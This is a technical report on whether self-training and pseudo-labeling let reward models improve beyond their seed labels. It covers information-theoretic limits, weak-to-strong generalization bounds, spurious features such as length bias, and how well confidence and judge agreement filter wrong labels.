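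In a further experiment with the Pythia models, self-training cut the number of memorized text passages that the researchers could extract from the largest model from about 540 to about 34. The model's score on a science reasoning test rose by about 2.5 points. The inequality permits a model to lose information, in this case exact wording, while becoming more useful. These were small language models, not reward models, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how well it works for preference labels.

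The gains can also run out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a loop in which one model wrote math questions and another answered them, with the most frequent answer used as the pseudo-label. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked in round 4 of 15 and later declined. If accuracy had tracked the quantity in the inequality, a closed loop could not have produced the gains up to round 4.

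### When the human labels stay in the training data

The second premise fails for many reward models. For example, He, Wang and colleagues keep the seed labels in the training data throughout their loop, so the next model depends on the original human judgments directly, as well as through its predecessor. A later round can therefore recover information from the seed labels that an earlier round lost.

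This removes the step-by-step decline but not the overall limit. The seed labels are unchanged, so the model can never have more information than pretraining, the seed labels and the pool together contain.

Zenil and colleagues calculate how retained data can pull a model back. In their formula, each new model is a mixture of a fixed outside source P and the current model Q:

Q_t+1 = α P + (1 − α) Q_t

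Each round multiplies the remaining difference from P by 1 − α. If P makes up a tenth of the mixture, about 35% of the difference is left after ten rounds and 1% after 44. The difference still tends to zero if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the difference only falls towards half its original size.

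For a reward model, though, P stands for the people who labeled the seed data and their habits. In the earlier drug-dose example, keeping the seed comparisons in every round would stop the model from drifting away from its labelers but would also keep teaching it their preference for confident answers.

### Wrong answers can carry full information

Mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, and reliably wrong answers predict the right ones well. A labeler who is right 10% of the time provides 0.53 bits per label, the same as one who is right 90% of the time, because anyone who knows the labeler is usually wrong can reverse the answers. A reward model that is wrong about every dose question provides a full bit per question. Reversing its verdicts would raise its accuracy from 0% to 100% without adding any information about an individual question.

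Suppose a developer has divided all prompts into 1,000 slices and knows that the model is always wrong on one slice and always right on the rest, but does not know which slice's labels to reverse. Identifying that slice takes about 10 bits. If any number of slices might need reversing, identifying them takes 1,000 bits, one per slice. Even that is far less information than relabeling every case would require, which is how a small number of trusted labels could correct a very large number of pseudo-labels.

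In practice, developers don't have a list of the slices where a model has blind spots, and few models are wrong on every item in a slice. If a model is wrong on 80% of a slice, reversing its verdicts makes 80% of them right. If it is wrong on 50%, reversing them leaves its accuracy unchanged.

Researchers who look for truth inside language models run into the same problem. One method, Contrast-Consistent Search, finds a direction in a model's internal activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Its training objective does not determine which end of that direction means "true". Wen and colleagues therefore report the accuracy of whichever end did better on the known answers, which amounts to adding one bit of outside information.

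One bit of information, whether to reverse a method's answers, is sometimes not enough. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods on political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. Most methods found the leaning even when prompted for accuracy, because leaning was the more prominent feature to the model. Reversing those answers would only swap left and right, so the developer would have to know that the method had found the wrong feature.

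Theorems based on expansion show that the data themselves can sometimes correct wrong labels, if the wrongly labeled cases have enough correctly labeled neighbors. But Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data cannot in general show whether imperfect labels will help, which is a reason not to count on this correction.

### What "Why Self-Rewarding Works" guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a language model can improve over repeated rounds with no outside feedback, and that the influence of a poor starting point fades exponentially. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result because Fu and colleagues measure improvement differently.

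In their setting the policy is also its own reward model. Its reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that response. In each round the model generates n pairs of responses, and training shifts it towards the higher-scoring ones while a penalty keeps it near its previous version. The proof assumes that:

- the ideal updated model is one that the training procedure could represent;
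- in every round and for every prompt, the model gives its favorite response a probability of at least c;
- the favorite always leads the runner-up by a margin of at least γ, measured in log probability.

Let κ₀ be the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability for its favorite response. A hesitant model has a large κ₀. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favorite a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability and leaving out logarithmic factors, at most about:

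(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the samples per round roughly halves it. The second term in the brackets is the effect of the starting model. With 10,000 samples per round and c = 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3.

The "favorite" is whichever response the final model gives the highest probability. The formula does not refer to a correct response or to what people prefer, so a model that came to assign 99% probability to a dangerous dose would count as a success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external true preference, yet they also present the result as a theoretical safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem does not support that claim, because it limits how often the model remains uncertain, and a biased model can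 be highly confident.

The result also depends more on its assumptions than the title suggests. Since c applies to the starting model too, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the starting model's term is never larger than the permanent term beside it. Going from one round to infinitely many therefore improves the bound by at most a factor of two. Repeated rounds may help more than that in practice, but this bound does not show it.

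He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied the same sharpening process and checked it against correct answers. When a model rewards itself for agreeing with its own most common answer, a full update raises that answer's probability p to:

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. With β at 1, an answer with a probability of 60% rises to 80% after one round and 92% after two, whether it is right or wrong.

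They then trained a small Qwen model on 25 math problems, one at a time, using a reward almost identical to that of Fu and colleagues. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favored. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. On a larger training set, self-rewarded models at first kept up with models trained on correct answers, but their accuracy later collapsed. He, Zuo and colleagues consider eventual collapse inevitable, but *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that models that started out confident never collapsed, even in much longer training.

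### What the inequality rules out

A self-training loop cannot learn a fact about people's preferences that is missing from its pretraining text, seed labels and pool of unjudged responses. If a hospital changed its dosing rules last week, for example, a million pseudo-labels from last month's reward model will not reflect the change. The same limit applies to checking the model. If the data contain no evidence about whether its judgments on a subset of cases are correct, no calculation on those data can determine it.

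The inequality allows a reward model to become more accurate, outperform the people who labeled its data, and even correct their systematic errors. Li and colleagues describe their framework as mainly qualitative and leave open how errors in an outside signal spread through repeated training. In the drug-dose example, the pretraining text may well contain the correct doses, while the seed labels teach the model to favor confident answers. Both the correct doses and the preference for confident answers are within the ceiling, and the inequality does not determine which self-training will strengthen.

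## When a model can correct the labels it learned from

In research on self-training, the teacher is whatever assigns the pseudo-labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. A reward model's teacher is usually an earlier version of itself, but a teacher can also be a smaller model or a simple rule. A student that reproduced every label, including the mistakes, would be exactly as accurate as its teacher, but in practice students are often more accurate. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this happens when a student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without also getting other cases wrong.

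Their example is a set of movie reviews. The teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabeled. The rule makes mistakes, for instance when a glowing review describes a villain's horrible crimes. A student that only counts words can match the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, and then it learns nothing more than the rule. Another student might use SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into numbers reflecting its meaning. Glowing reviews get similar numbers whichever of the two words they contain, so this student can't easily give them different labels.

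### How neighbors outvote a wrong label

The theory depends on three definitions. The neighborhood of a case is the set of small variations on it, such as paraphrases of a text. A student is robust at a case if it gives the case and all its neighbors the same label. A weaker version lets a small fraction of the neighbors differ. Expansion means that the wrongly labeled cases have many correctly labeled neighbors.

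*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) measures expansion with a factor c. Any small set of cases with the same true label, combined with its neighbors, must be at least c times as large as the set alone. Suppose that the right label for 1,000 cases is A, that the teacher labels 100 of them B, and that c is 4. The 100 mislabeled cases and their neighbors then number at least 400, so at least 300 correctly labeled cases are neighbors of mislabeled ones.

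Two students can both be robust everywhere and still differ on the 100 wrong cases. If a student answers B on those cases, it must also answer B on their 300 neighbors, which contradicts 300 labels. A student that answers A throughout contradicts only 100. Training favors the student that contradicts fewer labels, which here is the one that is always right, even though nobody has identified the wrong labels.

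Real students fall between these extremes, so Wei and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here μ is the share of cases where a small variation would change the true label. If c is 5, the teacher's error is 10% and μ is zero, the student's error is at most 5%. The theorem requires c to be above 3, and at 3 the limit on the student's error is no lower than the teacher's error. The theorem also requires fewer than a third of the labels in each class to be wrong. Wei and colleagues set these conditions because a student could otherwise amplify the teacher's mistakes.

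Training must also penalize the student for changing its answer between variations of the same case. The basic loop for reward models has no such penalty, so a developer would have to add one or hope that ordinary training makes the model consistent enough.

Expansion is a property of all the cases that could occur, not of the training set, whose examples are usually far apart. Wei and colleagues illustrated this by using an image generator to search for neighbors of misclassified images among all the images it could produce. They found correctly classified images close by, while the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. The theory relies on the student to generalize across those gaps.

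### What Theorem 4.1 adds

Wei and colleagues assume a student that never changes its answer within a neighborhood, apart from a share of cases that they count against it. Lang and colleagues also prove versions for students that merely give most cases the same label as most of their neighbors. Their Theorem 4.1, in its simpler form, covers one group of cases that share a true label:

E ≤ 2α/(1 − 2α) × R + D + α × (1 − 1.5c)

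- E is the student's error, measured against the true labels.
- α is the share of pseudo-labels in the group that are wrong.
- R is the share of cases at which the student is not robust.
- D is the share of cases on which the student disagrees with the pseudo-label.
- c is the expansion factor, on a different scale from Wei and colleagues' factor.

For example, if the student is both right and robust on 90% of the correctly labeled cases and c is 0.8, the neighbors of those cases include more than 72% of the wrongly labeled cases. Because the student is robust on the original cases, it also gives those neighbors the right answer, despite their labels.

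Without expansion, the only guarantee is that E is at most D + α, because a student that gets a case wrong has either disagreed with a correct label or agreed with a wrong one. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and a fully robust student disagrees with 10% of the labels, as a perfect student would. Without expansion, its error could be as high as 20%. Expansion lowers that limit to 8% if c is 0.8 and to 5% if c is 1. For such a student, the theorem guarantees an improvement on the teacher only if c is above two thirds.

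The first term measures how much inconsistency raises the limit. When 11% of the labels are wrong, each percentage point of non-robust cases adds about 0.3 points to the limit. When 33% are wrong, it adds about 1.9 points, and when 45% are wrong, it adds 9.

### The test on movie reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on reviews from the film site IMDb, with the keyword rule as the teacher and a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT as the student. They trained the student five times and reported its worst error:

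| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the rule | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Limit on error from the theory | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Student's error on reviews the rule left unlabeled | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The student made fewer than half as many mistakes as the rule on negative reviews, but slightly more than the rule on positive ones. The theory distinguished these outcomes, since its limit on the student's error (from a tighter version of the theorem) was below the rule's error for negative reviews and above it for positive ones. This was a single small test with a very crude teacher, but it shows that a student can correct its teacher on one class and not the other.

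The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither keyword, although it had seen no labels for such reviews. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion and prove a separate limit for it. In a reward-model loop, the corresponding cases are the pairs below the confidence threshold. The student can learn about these pairs from their labeled neighbors, if they have any.

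To measure expansion, Lang and colleagues generated neighbors with a paraphrasing model and had GPT-4 write versions that contained the correct keyword. They then retrained the student on many samples and used the lowest value of c as an estimate of the worst case, which is computationally intractable to find exactly. They also needed the true labels to separate the correctly labeled reviews from the others. A developer with a pool of unjudged pairs doesn't have those labels, and would have to collect some human judgments before checking whether the theorem applies.

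### When most of the labels in a region are wrong

Theorem 4.1 assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong in each true-label group. If this assumption fails, a robust student can replace correct labels with wrong ones, because it predicts whichever label is more common among neighbors.

In the invented drug-dose example, labelers chose the wrong answer in 200 of 300 comparisons. A student that applies one rule to all 300 can prefer correct doses, which contradicts 200 labels, or confident-sounding answers, which contradicts 100. Training favors the second rule because it contradicts fewer labels, and the student then reverses the 100 labels that were right. Likewise, in the earlier 1,000-label example, the model discarded the few correct labels on well-written falsehoods.

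This can happen even when the group's overall error rate is low. The dose mistakes are only 2% of the 10,000 seed comparisons, so the group could easily meet the one-half condition. But the wrong labels are clustered. If neighbors are paraphrases, the neighbors of a dose question are other dose questions, most of them also mislabeled. The region then has few correctly labeled neighbors, so expansion fails there.

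The outcome may be better if the model treats a broader range of cases as similar. A language model might represent "this answer states the correct fact" in much the same way for medicine, history and cooking. Dose questions would then have many correctly labeled neighbors in other subjects, which could outweigh the wrong labels. Optimists and pessimists about self-training therefore partly disagree about which cases a pretrained model treats as similar, and only experiments on the particular model can settle that.

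For reward models, the choice of groups also matters. The order of the two responses in a comparison is arbitrary, so grouping pairs by whether the first or second response is better reveals little. Grouping them by whether the longer or shorter response is truly better is more useful, because a teacher that favors length may be right about nearly all the pairs in which the longer response is better and wrong about most of the others.

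Measurements by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this concern is realistic. On their length pairs, reward models chose the shorter version much less often than people did. The gap is large enough that the models must have disagreed with people on at least 40% of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter version, and the true figure could be well over half. The researchers deliberately exaggerated the differences in length, so ordinary data may be less extreme.

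### How self-training can remove a spurious feature

Chen and colleagues, whose experiment with colored digits appeared earlier, offer the best reply to the pessimists. They prove that self-training can remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature, one that matched the right answer in the labeled data only by coincidence. No one has to identify the feature or supply new labels.

In their setting, the model's score has two parts:

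score = w₁ × signal + w₂ × spurious feature

In the unlabeled data, the spurious feature is unrelated to the right answer. The sign of the score is the model's answer, and its size is the model's confidence. Self-training lowers the average of e^(−|score|), which pushes positive scores up and negative scores down. Chen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training on hard pseudo-labels and refreshing them after every small update. They also keep the overall size of the weights fixed, so the model can't lower its loss just by scaling up all its scores.

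Suppose the signal contributes 3 to the score and the spurious feature is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. The average loss is (e^−2 + e^−4)/2, or about 0.077. Without the spurious feature, the loss would be e^−3, or about 0.050. Subtracting 1 from the score increases the loss more than adding 1 reduces it, so training reduces the feature's weight.

Under the conditions of the theorem, w₂ shrinks towards zero at a steady proportional rate. Cutting it to a tenth takes some number of steps, and cutting it to a hundredth takes about twice as many. The conditions are that:

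- the signal separates the classes well in the unlabeled data;
- the starting model is fairly accurate on those data;
- the starting model relies mainly on the signal and only slightly on the spurious feature.

Two cases show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose first that the signal contributes nothing to the scores. Without the spurious feature, every score is zero and the loss is 1. If the feature adds or subtracts 1 from each score, the loss falls to e^−1, about 0.37. Training therefore increases w₂, and the model becomes more confident in answers unrelated to the truth.

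Even an accurate starting model can come to rely more on the spurious feature. Suppose the signal contributes 20 to the score in 99 cases out of 100 and nothing in the remaining one. The model is already so confident about the 99 that their losses are almost zero, whatever the spurious feature adds. The remaining case therefore determines the direction of training, and its loss falls if w₂ grows. To exclude this situation, Chen and colleagues assume that the signal's contributions are spread smoothly around each cluster's center, so that there are enough cases of moderate confidence in which the spurious feature does noticeable harm.

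They also trained a network to recognize gender in photographs of celebrities. Hair color matched gender perfectly in the labeled photographs but not in the unlabeled ones. Self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, and most of the photographs it corrected were ones the first model had gotten wrong because of hair color. In a version of the digit task with only two classes, accuracy rose from 94% to 96%. Out of 10,000 answers, self-training corrected 349 and made 86 correct ones wrong. For more than 90% of the images, the scores changed as the theory predicts, growing in size and varying less with color.

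In the earlier ten-digit experiment, self-training helped a starting model that was 82% accurate on the new images but harmed one that was 72% accurate, so the margin can be narrow. To know which situation they were in, a developer would need labels for some of the new images. Accuracy on the original data would not help, because color predicts the digit well there.

### Response length as the spurious feature

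If a reward model relies on response length as a spurious feature, the theorem suggests two main conditions for removing that reliance. Length must not predict quality in the unjudged pairs, and the first reward model's score gaps must depend mainly on quality.

Developers can work towards the first condition without collecting judgments. For example, they could have a language model pad one randomly chosen response in each pair. Length would then be a poor guide to which response was better, as long as the padding did not make responses noticeably worse. Gathering more pairs might not help on its own. If the better responses in the pool are usually longer, as they were in the seed labels, length and quality are still correlated, and nothing in self-training favors quality over length.

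The pairs also need clear differences in quality. Two responses from the same policy to the same prompt are often about equally good, so quality contributes almost nothing to the gap. This is close to the case where the signal contributes nothing and training on the model's own verdicts strengthens the spurious feature. Pairing responses from a strong and a weak model creates larger differences in quality, but it can also bring back the correlation if the strong model writes longer responses.

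A confidence threshold can also restore the correlation. Suppose the better response is longer in exactly half of the pairs. Quality adds 1 to the better response's score, and length adds 0.5 to the longer one's. When the better response is longer, the score gap is 1.5 and the model prefers it with probability 0.82. When it is shorter, the gap is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only the pairs in which the better response is longer. These pairs are all labeled correctly, but the next model could fit the labels perfectly using length alone. Chen and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because it uses all the unlabeled data.

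Their labels are also more up to date than those in a typical reward-model loop, which assigns labels once per round and then trains on them for many steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that more rounds with less training in each may work better. They report that their conclusions also held for more common versions of pseudo-labeling, which they tested only in simple simulations.

### Weak teachers and strong students

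Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiments on students that surpass their teachers. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for the people, they used a small language model. They trained it on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They then trained another copy of the large model on true labels to find out what it could achieve, and calculated the performance gap recovered:

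(student − teacher) / (large model trained on true labels − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 65%, and the large model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between the teacher and the large model.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. When training also reinforced the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, it typically recovered nearly 80%.

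Reward modeling gave the weakest results. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 75%, a student that recovered 10% would reach 61.5% accuracy. The "true" labels were human preferences, so the experiment measured how well a student could recover human judgment from a teacher's poor imitation of it, and could not show a student surpassing people.

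Burns and colleagues tried several remedies. Training the student to predict the text of the responses first, without the preference labels, raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining this with stopping training at the best moment brought the share to 30–40%, but the researchers needed the true labels to find that moment. Bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one, helped in chess but not in reward modeling. This result is discouraging for repeated rounds of self-training, although those normally keep the model the same size.

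The students also copied their teachers' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with a 70% accurate teacher 70% of the time, but the students' rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than their teachers' accuracy. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen all the data once. Larger students still copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, and further tests suggested that students do better when the teacher's mistakes are hard to imitate.

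This last result may not carry over to human labels. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would make human mistakes easy to imitate. A larger model may find no pattern in a small model's mistakes, but the human writing it was trained on contains many examples of people preferring confident-sounding answers.

Later work suggests that students can draw more from pretraining. Wen and colleagues' label-free method, for instance, matched or beat training on human labels for assistant responses. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of such gains for simple two-layer reward models. In this theory, the strong model starts with a small set of directions that contains the relevant feature, but it has not yet learned the feature itself. The weak model's labels are enough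 for it to find the feature, and the number of training steps depends on the size of that set rather than the number of input dimensions.

However, the weak model's own errors limit how close a match to the true feature the theory can guarantee. The theory therefore explains how a strong model can learn a task efficiently from a flawed teacher, but not how it could correct the teacher's systematic errors. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines whether reward models keep their gains from a weak teacher when the preferences in the test data differ from those in training.

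### Which errors the student inherits

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out which of a teacher's errors reach the student in linear regression, where a model's output is a weighted sum of features. The student learns fastest along the directions in the data where its features vary most. After a given amount of training, it has learned these leading directions but little of the rest, which form the tail.

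The student inherits all of the teacher's error in the directions it has learned. In the tail, the directions it has not learned, the error shrinks by a factor that depends on a quantity δ between 0 and ½. When δ is 0.1, about 4% of the tail error remains. If the teacher's error is spread evenly over 100 directions and the student has learned ten of them, it inherits all of the error in those ten and 4% of the rest, or about 14% of the total. If the whole error lies in one of the learned directions, the student inherits all of it.

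Random error tends to be spread across many directions, so a student can filter out much of it. A reward model's preference for length is more likely to lie in a single leading direction, because responses vary greatly in length and the feature is easy to learn. This claim about length is an inference from the theory, since Wu and colleagues did not test reward models. Li and Cai likewise find that a teacher's value depends on which part of its error the student transmits, as well as on its accuracy.

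The analysis also explains why stopping early can help. As the student trains longer, it learns more directions and fully copies more of the teacher's error. This fits the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw during training.

Another kind of error persists when the teacher cannot represent a feature that matters. The student then learns from the teacher's labels to ignore that feature, even if the student could have used it. Wu and colleagues call this a blind spot, while this report uses the term more broadly for any kind of case that a reward model reliably gets wrong. The resulting error is half the square of the missing weight, so a missing weight of 0.6 produces an error of 0.18. More pseudo-labels reduce the student's own training error but leave this error unchanged.

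Wu and colleagues prove that a student can outperform its teacher, even when both have the same architecture, as in self-training. But they assume that the teacher has no such blind spots and that the right answer depends on only a few directions. Under those assumptions, the teacher's remaining error is noise from its training, which a student can filter out.

This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' proof that self-training can remove a spurious feature completely, because the two papers use different labels. Wu and colleagues' student learns to match the teacher's exact scores, so if length raises the teacher's scores, it comes to raise the student's too. Chen and colleagues' student is trained only on the sign of the score, and its labels change as it learns. A reward-model loop with hard labels is closer to Chen and colleagues' setup, which gives it some chance of losing a mild preference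 for length. A loop that trains each new model to reproduce the old one's scores would mostly pass that preference on.

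## Whether confidence and agreement reveal wrong labels

Defenders of self-training usually answer such worries by noting that developers can filter out unreliable pseudo-labels before training. He, Wang and colleagues, for example, expected their confidence threshold to stop most bad labels from spreading. A filter can do this only if wrong labels differ from right ones in some way that developers can observe without knowing the answers. Developers have tried three such signs: the model's confidence in a label, agreement among several verdicts on the same pair, and agreement between one training round and the next.

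### Filtering by confidence

A confidence threshold works well if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. *WildReward* (2026) provides good evidence that reward models can be calibrated. It describes models trained on 186,000 pieces of feedback from ordinary chatbot conversations, in which users had praised, corrected or rejected a response. On the "Normal" part of RM-Bench, a standard test, confidence differed from accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for an older reward model. Accuracy was about 78% on all response pairs and 87% on the half with the widest score gaps.

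These figures imply that the filter removed about 70% of the errors along with half of the pairs. Unjudged pairs are easy to obtain, so it is worth losing half of them to remove that many errors. One would expect this result if most errors are random, because close calls and random slips both narrow the score gap.

Missing coverage is harder to catch. The threshold helps only if the model is less confident about unfamiliar pairs, and the usual training loss doesn't ensure this. In the earlier tax-law example, a clearly written wrong answer could outscore a correct one by a wide margin.

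Systematic error is harder still, because the model can learn a consistent mistake as confidently as it learns a correct pattern.

### A slice that passes every threshold

Suppose a reward model labels 10,000 pairs, all with 95% confidence. It is right slightly more than 95% of the time on 9,500 of them and always wrong on the other 500.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Confidence | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
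| Ordinary | 9,500 | 95% | 9,215 (97%) |
| Blind spot | 500 | 95% | 0 (0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 9,215 (92%) |

Confidence exceeds accuracy by 2.85 points overall, almost the same calibration error as in the WildReward test. A good average therefore can't rule out such a blind spot, though this doesn't show that the WildReward models have one. A confidence threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 keeps all 500 wrong labels in the slice, while a threshold of 0.96 removes every label, right or wrong. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 95 points on the slice, but a developer would need to know which pairs belong to it and which responses are really better to discover that.

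A filter can even increase the blind spot's share of the training data. Suppose a confidence threshold removes the less certain half of the ordinary pairs but keeps all 500 pairs from the blind spot. This leaves 4,750 ordinary pairs, of which 99% have correct labels. The ordinary labels are now more accurate, but the blind spot makes up 9.5% of the data instead of 5%, and the overall accuracy of the labels has fallen from 92% to just under 90%.

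In the WildReward test, accuracy kept rising with the threshold, which is evidence against a large blind spot of this kind but doesn't rule out a small one. The wrong labels that passed the filter make up about 6.5% of all pairs, and the published averages don't show whether those errors are scattered or share some feature. Calibration curves that average over all pairs, including the ones He, Wang and colleagues drew for their self-trained models, can't show this either.

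Other results in the WildReward paper show that a model can score well on average and still do badly on one kind of comparison. RM-Bench also has a "Hard" part, which tests whether a model can choose the factually correct response despite misleading cues such as length and style. One model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only 42.1% on the Hard part, where guessing would give 50%. Random errors would move a score towards 50%, so a score this far below it suggests that the model consistently gives higher scores to the wrong kind of response. The larger WildReward model reached 69.7% on the same pairs, so the weakness is avoidable. The results don't show how confident the models were, so a confidence threshold might have removed some of these errors.

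### Asking for several verdicts

In a generative reward model, a language model writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one. Because the model samples its words at random, its verdict can change between runs, so developers can run it several times and take a majority vote. An ordinary reward model gives the same pair the same scores every time, so checking for agreement requires several models or several versions of the pair.

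If each verdict has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority of nine verdicts on the same pair is right 90% of the time. But a model can also average 70% by always being right on 70% of pairs and always wrong on the rest. Voting then leaves accuracy at 70%, and the nine verdicts are unanimous on every pair, including those the model gets wrong.

Real models fall between these extremes, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. If k verdicts have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent verdicts:

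k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation for repeated verdicts from the same model. On LLMBar, a test of how well judges assess instruction-following, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models. By the formula, nine verdicts with that correlation are equivalent to barely more than one independent verdict. For MiniMax models the correlation was about 0.7, so nine verdicts equal about 1.4 independent ones.

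Combining different models helps, but less than it would if they were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

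In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one item that all nine got wrong. If the judges gave the same wrong answer on all 51, a developer who kept only unanimous labels would get a training set with 15% wrong labels. About half of the mistakes on those 51 items came from choosing the label "contradiction" too often. These items were classification questions, not preference pairs, but the 5.1% that every judge got wrong is very close in size to the hypothetical blind spot above.

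Judges built in different ways can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialized decision model, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The data could not separate several possible causes, including shared training and disagreement among the human raters, so some of the "errors" may reflect an unclear standard.

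Agreement can reveal a systematic error if the repeated questions vary the feature that causes it. Swapping the order of two responses exposes a bias towards whichever comes first, and adding meaningless padding to one of them exposes a bias towards length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used a padding test and measured a length bias of 0.547 for a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax. In the drug-dose example, rewriting the correct answer in a more confident tone might change the verdict, although rewording the question would reveal nothing. The developer would already have to suspect that tone was the problem to run that test.

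### ConsistRM and the memory of earlier rounds

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, combine agreement across samples with agreement across training rounds. Their generative reward model judges each pair eight times. Each verdict counts as −1 if it favors the first response and +1 if it favors the second. The pseudo-label is the sign of a sum:

average of the current verdicts + average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels

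For example, if the current verdicts average −0.2 and the earlier labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.3, so the label favors the second response. If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label in that round. The model gets a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and −1 for each that contradicts it. Among critiques with a matching verdict, those most similar to the rest get a bonus of 0.1.

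The memory of earlier labels protects against random changes of verdict, but it also makes early mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a pair has one earlier label, −1, which is wrong. If seven of the eight new verdicts are correct, they average 0.75, and adding the earlier label gives −0.25, so the pair keeps its wrong label. Even if all eight are correct, the sum is only zero, and the pair goes unlabeled for a round.

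Liang and colleagues tested several versions on five reward-model benchmarks. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Majority-vote labels | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| ConsistRM labels, no critique bonus | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Full ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Much of ConsistRM's lead over training on human labels came from the critique bonus, which the model trained on human labels didn't get. With the labels alone, ConsistRM roughly matched training on human labels, slightly ahead with the smaller model and slightly behind with the larger. That still strongly supports the claim that self-training saves labels. Majority voting did less well than its average score suggests. With the larger model, it lowered the score on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, from 78.8 to 74.2.

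Liang and colleagues then tested the method on the larger model with parts removed. Without the memory, the average score fell from 73.5 to 70.4, slightly below the score before any training. Without the current verdicts, it fell only to 72.3. Under the formula, a label that depends only on earlier labels always repeats the first one, so this version amounts to training on labels fixed at the start. Most of ConsistRM's advantage over plain voting may therefore come from keeping the labels stable rather than from correcting them.

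Some correction seems to have happened during training, since the share of pseudo-labels that matched the human labels rose from 80% to 91.5%. Liang and colleagues also retrained the model without the pseudo-labels that conflicted with human ones, and the average score barely changed (73.3 instead of 73.5). They attribute this to the small share of wrong labels in the later stages, about 9.5%. The result is good evidence that the errors left by the filter did little harm on average, but five benchmark averages can easily miss a small group of cases where the errors all point the same way.

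Confidence was a worse guide than agreement. When the researchers rewarded critiques for confidence, measured by word probabilities, instead of for similarity to each other, the smaller model's average on two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to about 65.4. They think the model learned to be overconfident in wrong words.

The method also depended on human labels, though it is described as free of human annotation. Before training, Liang and colleagues used the human labels to remove every pair that the model judged correctly in all eight samples. Any remaining pair that had received eight matching verdicts was therefore one the model had judged wrongly all eight times. The filtering made the training set harder and concentrated training on pairs where the model had something to learn. A developer without human labels could not have filtered the pairs this way.

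### Majority votes in mathematics

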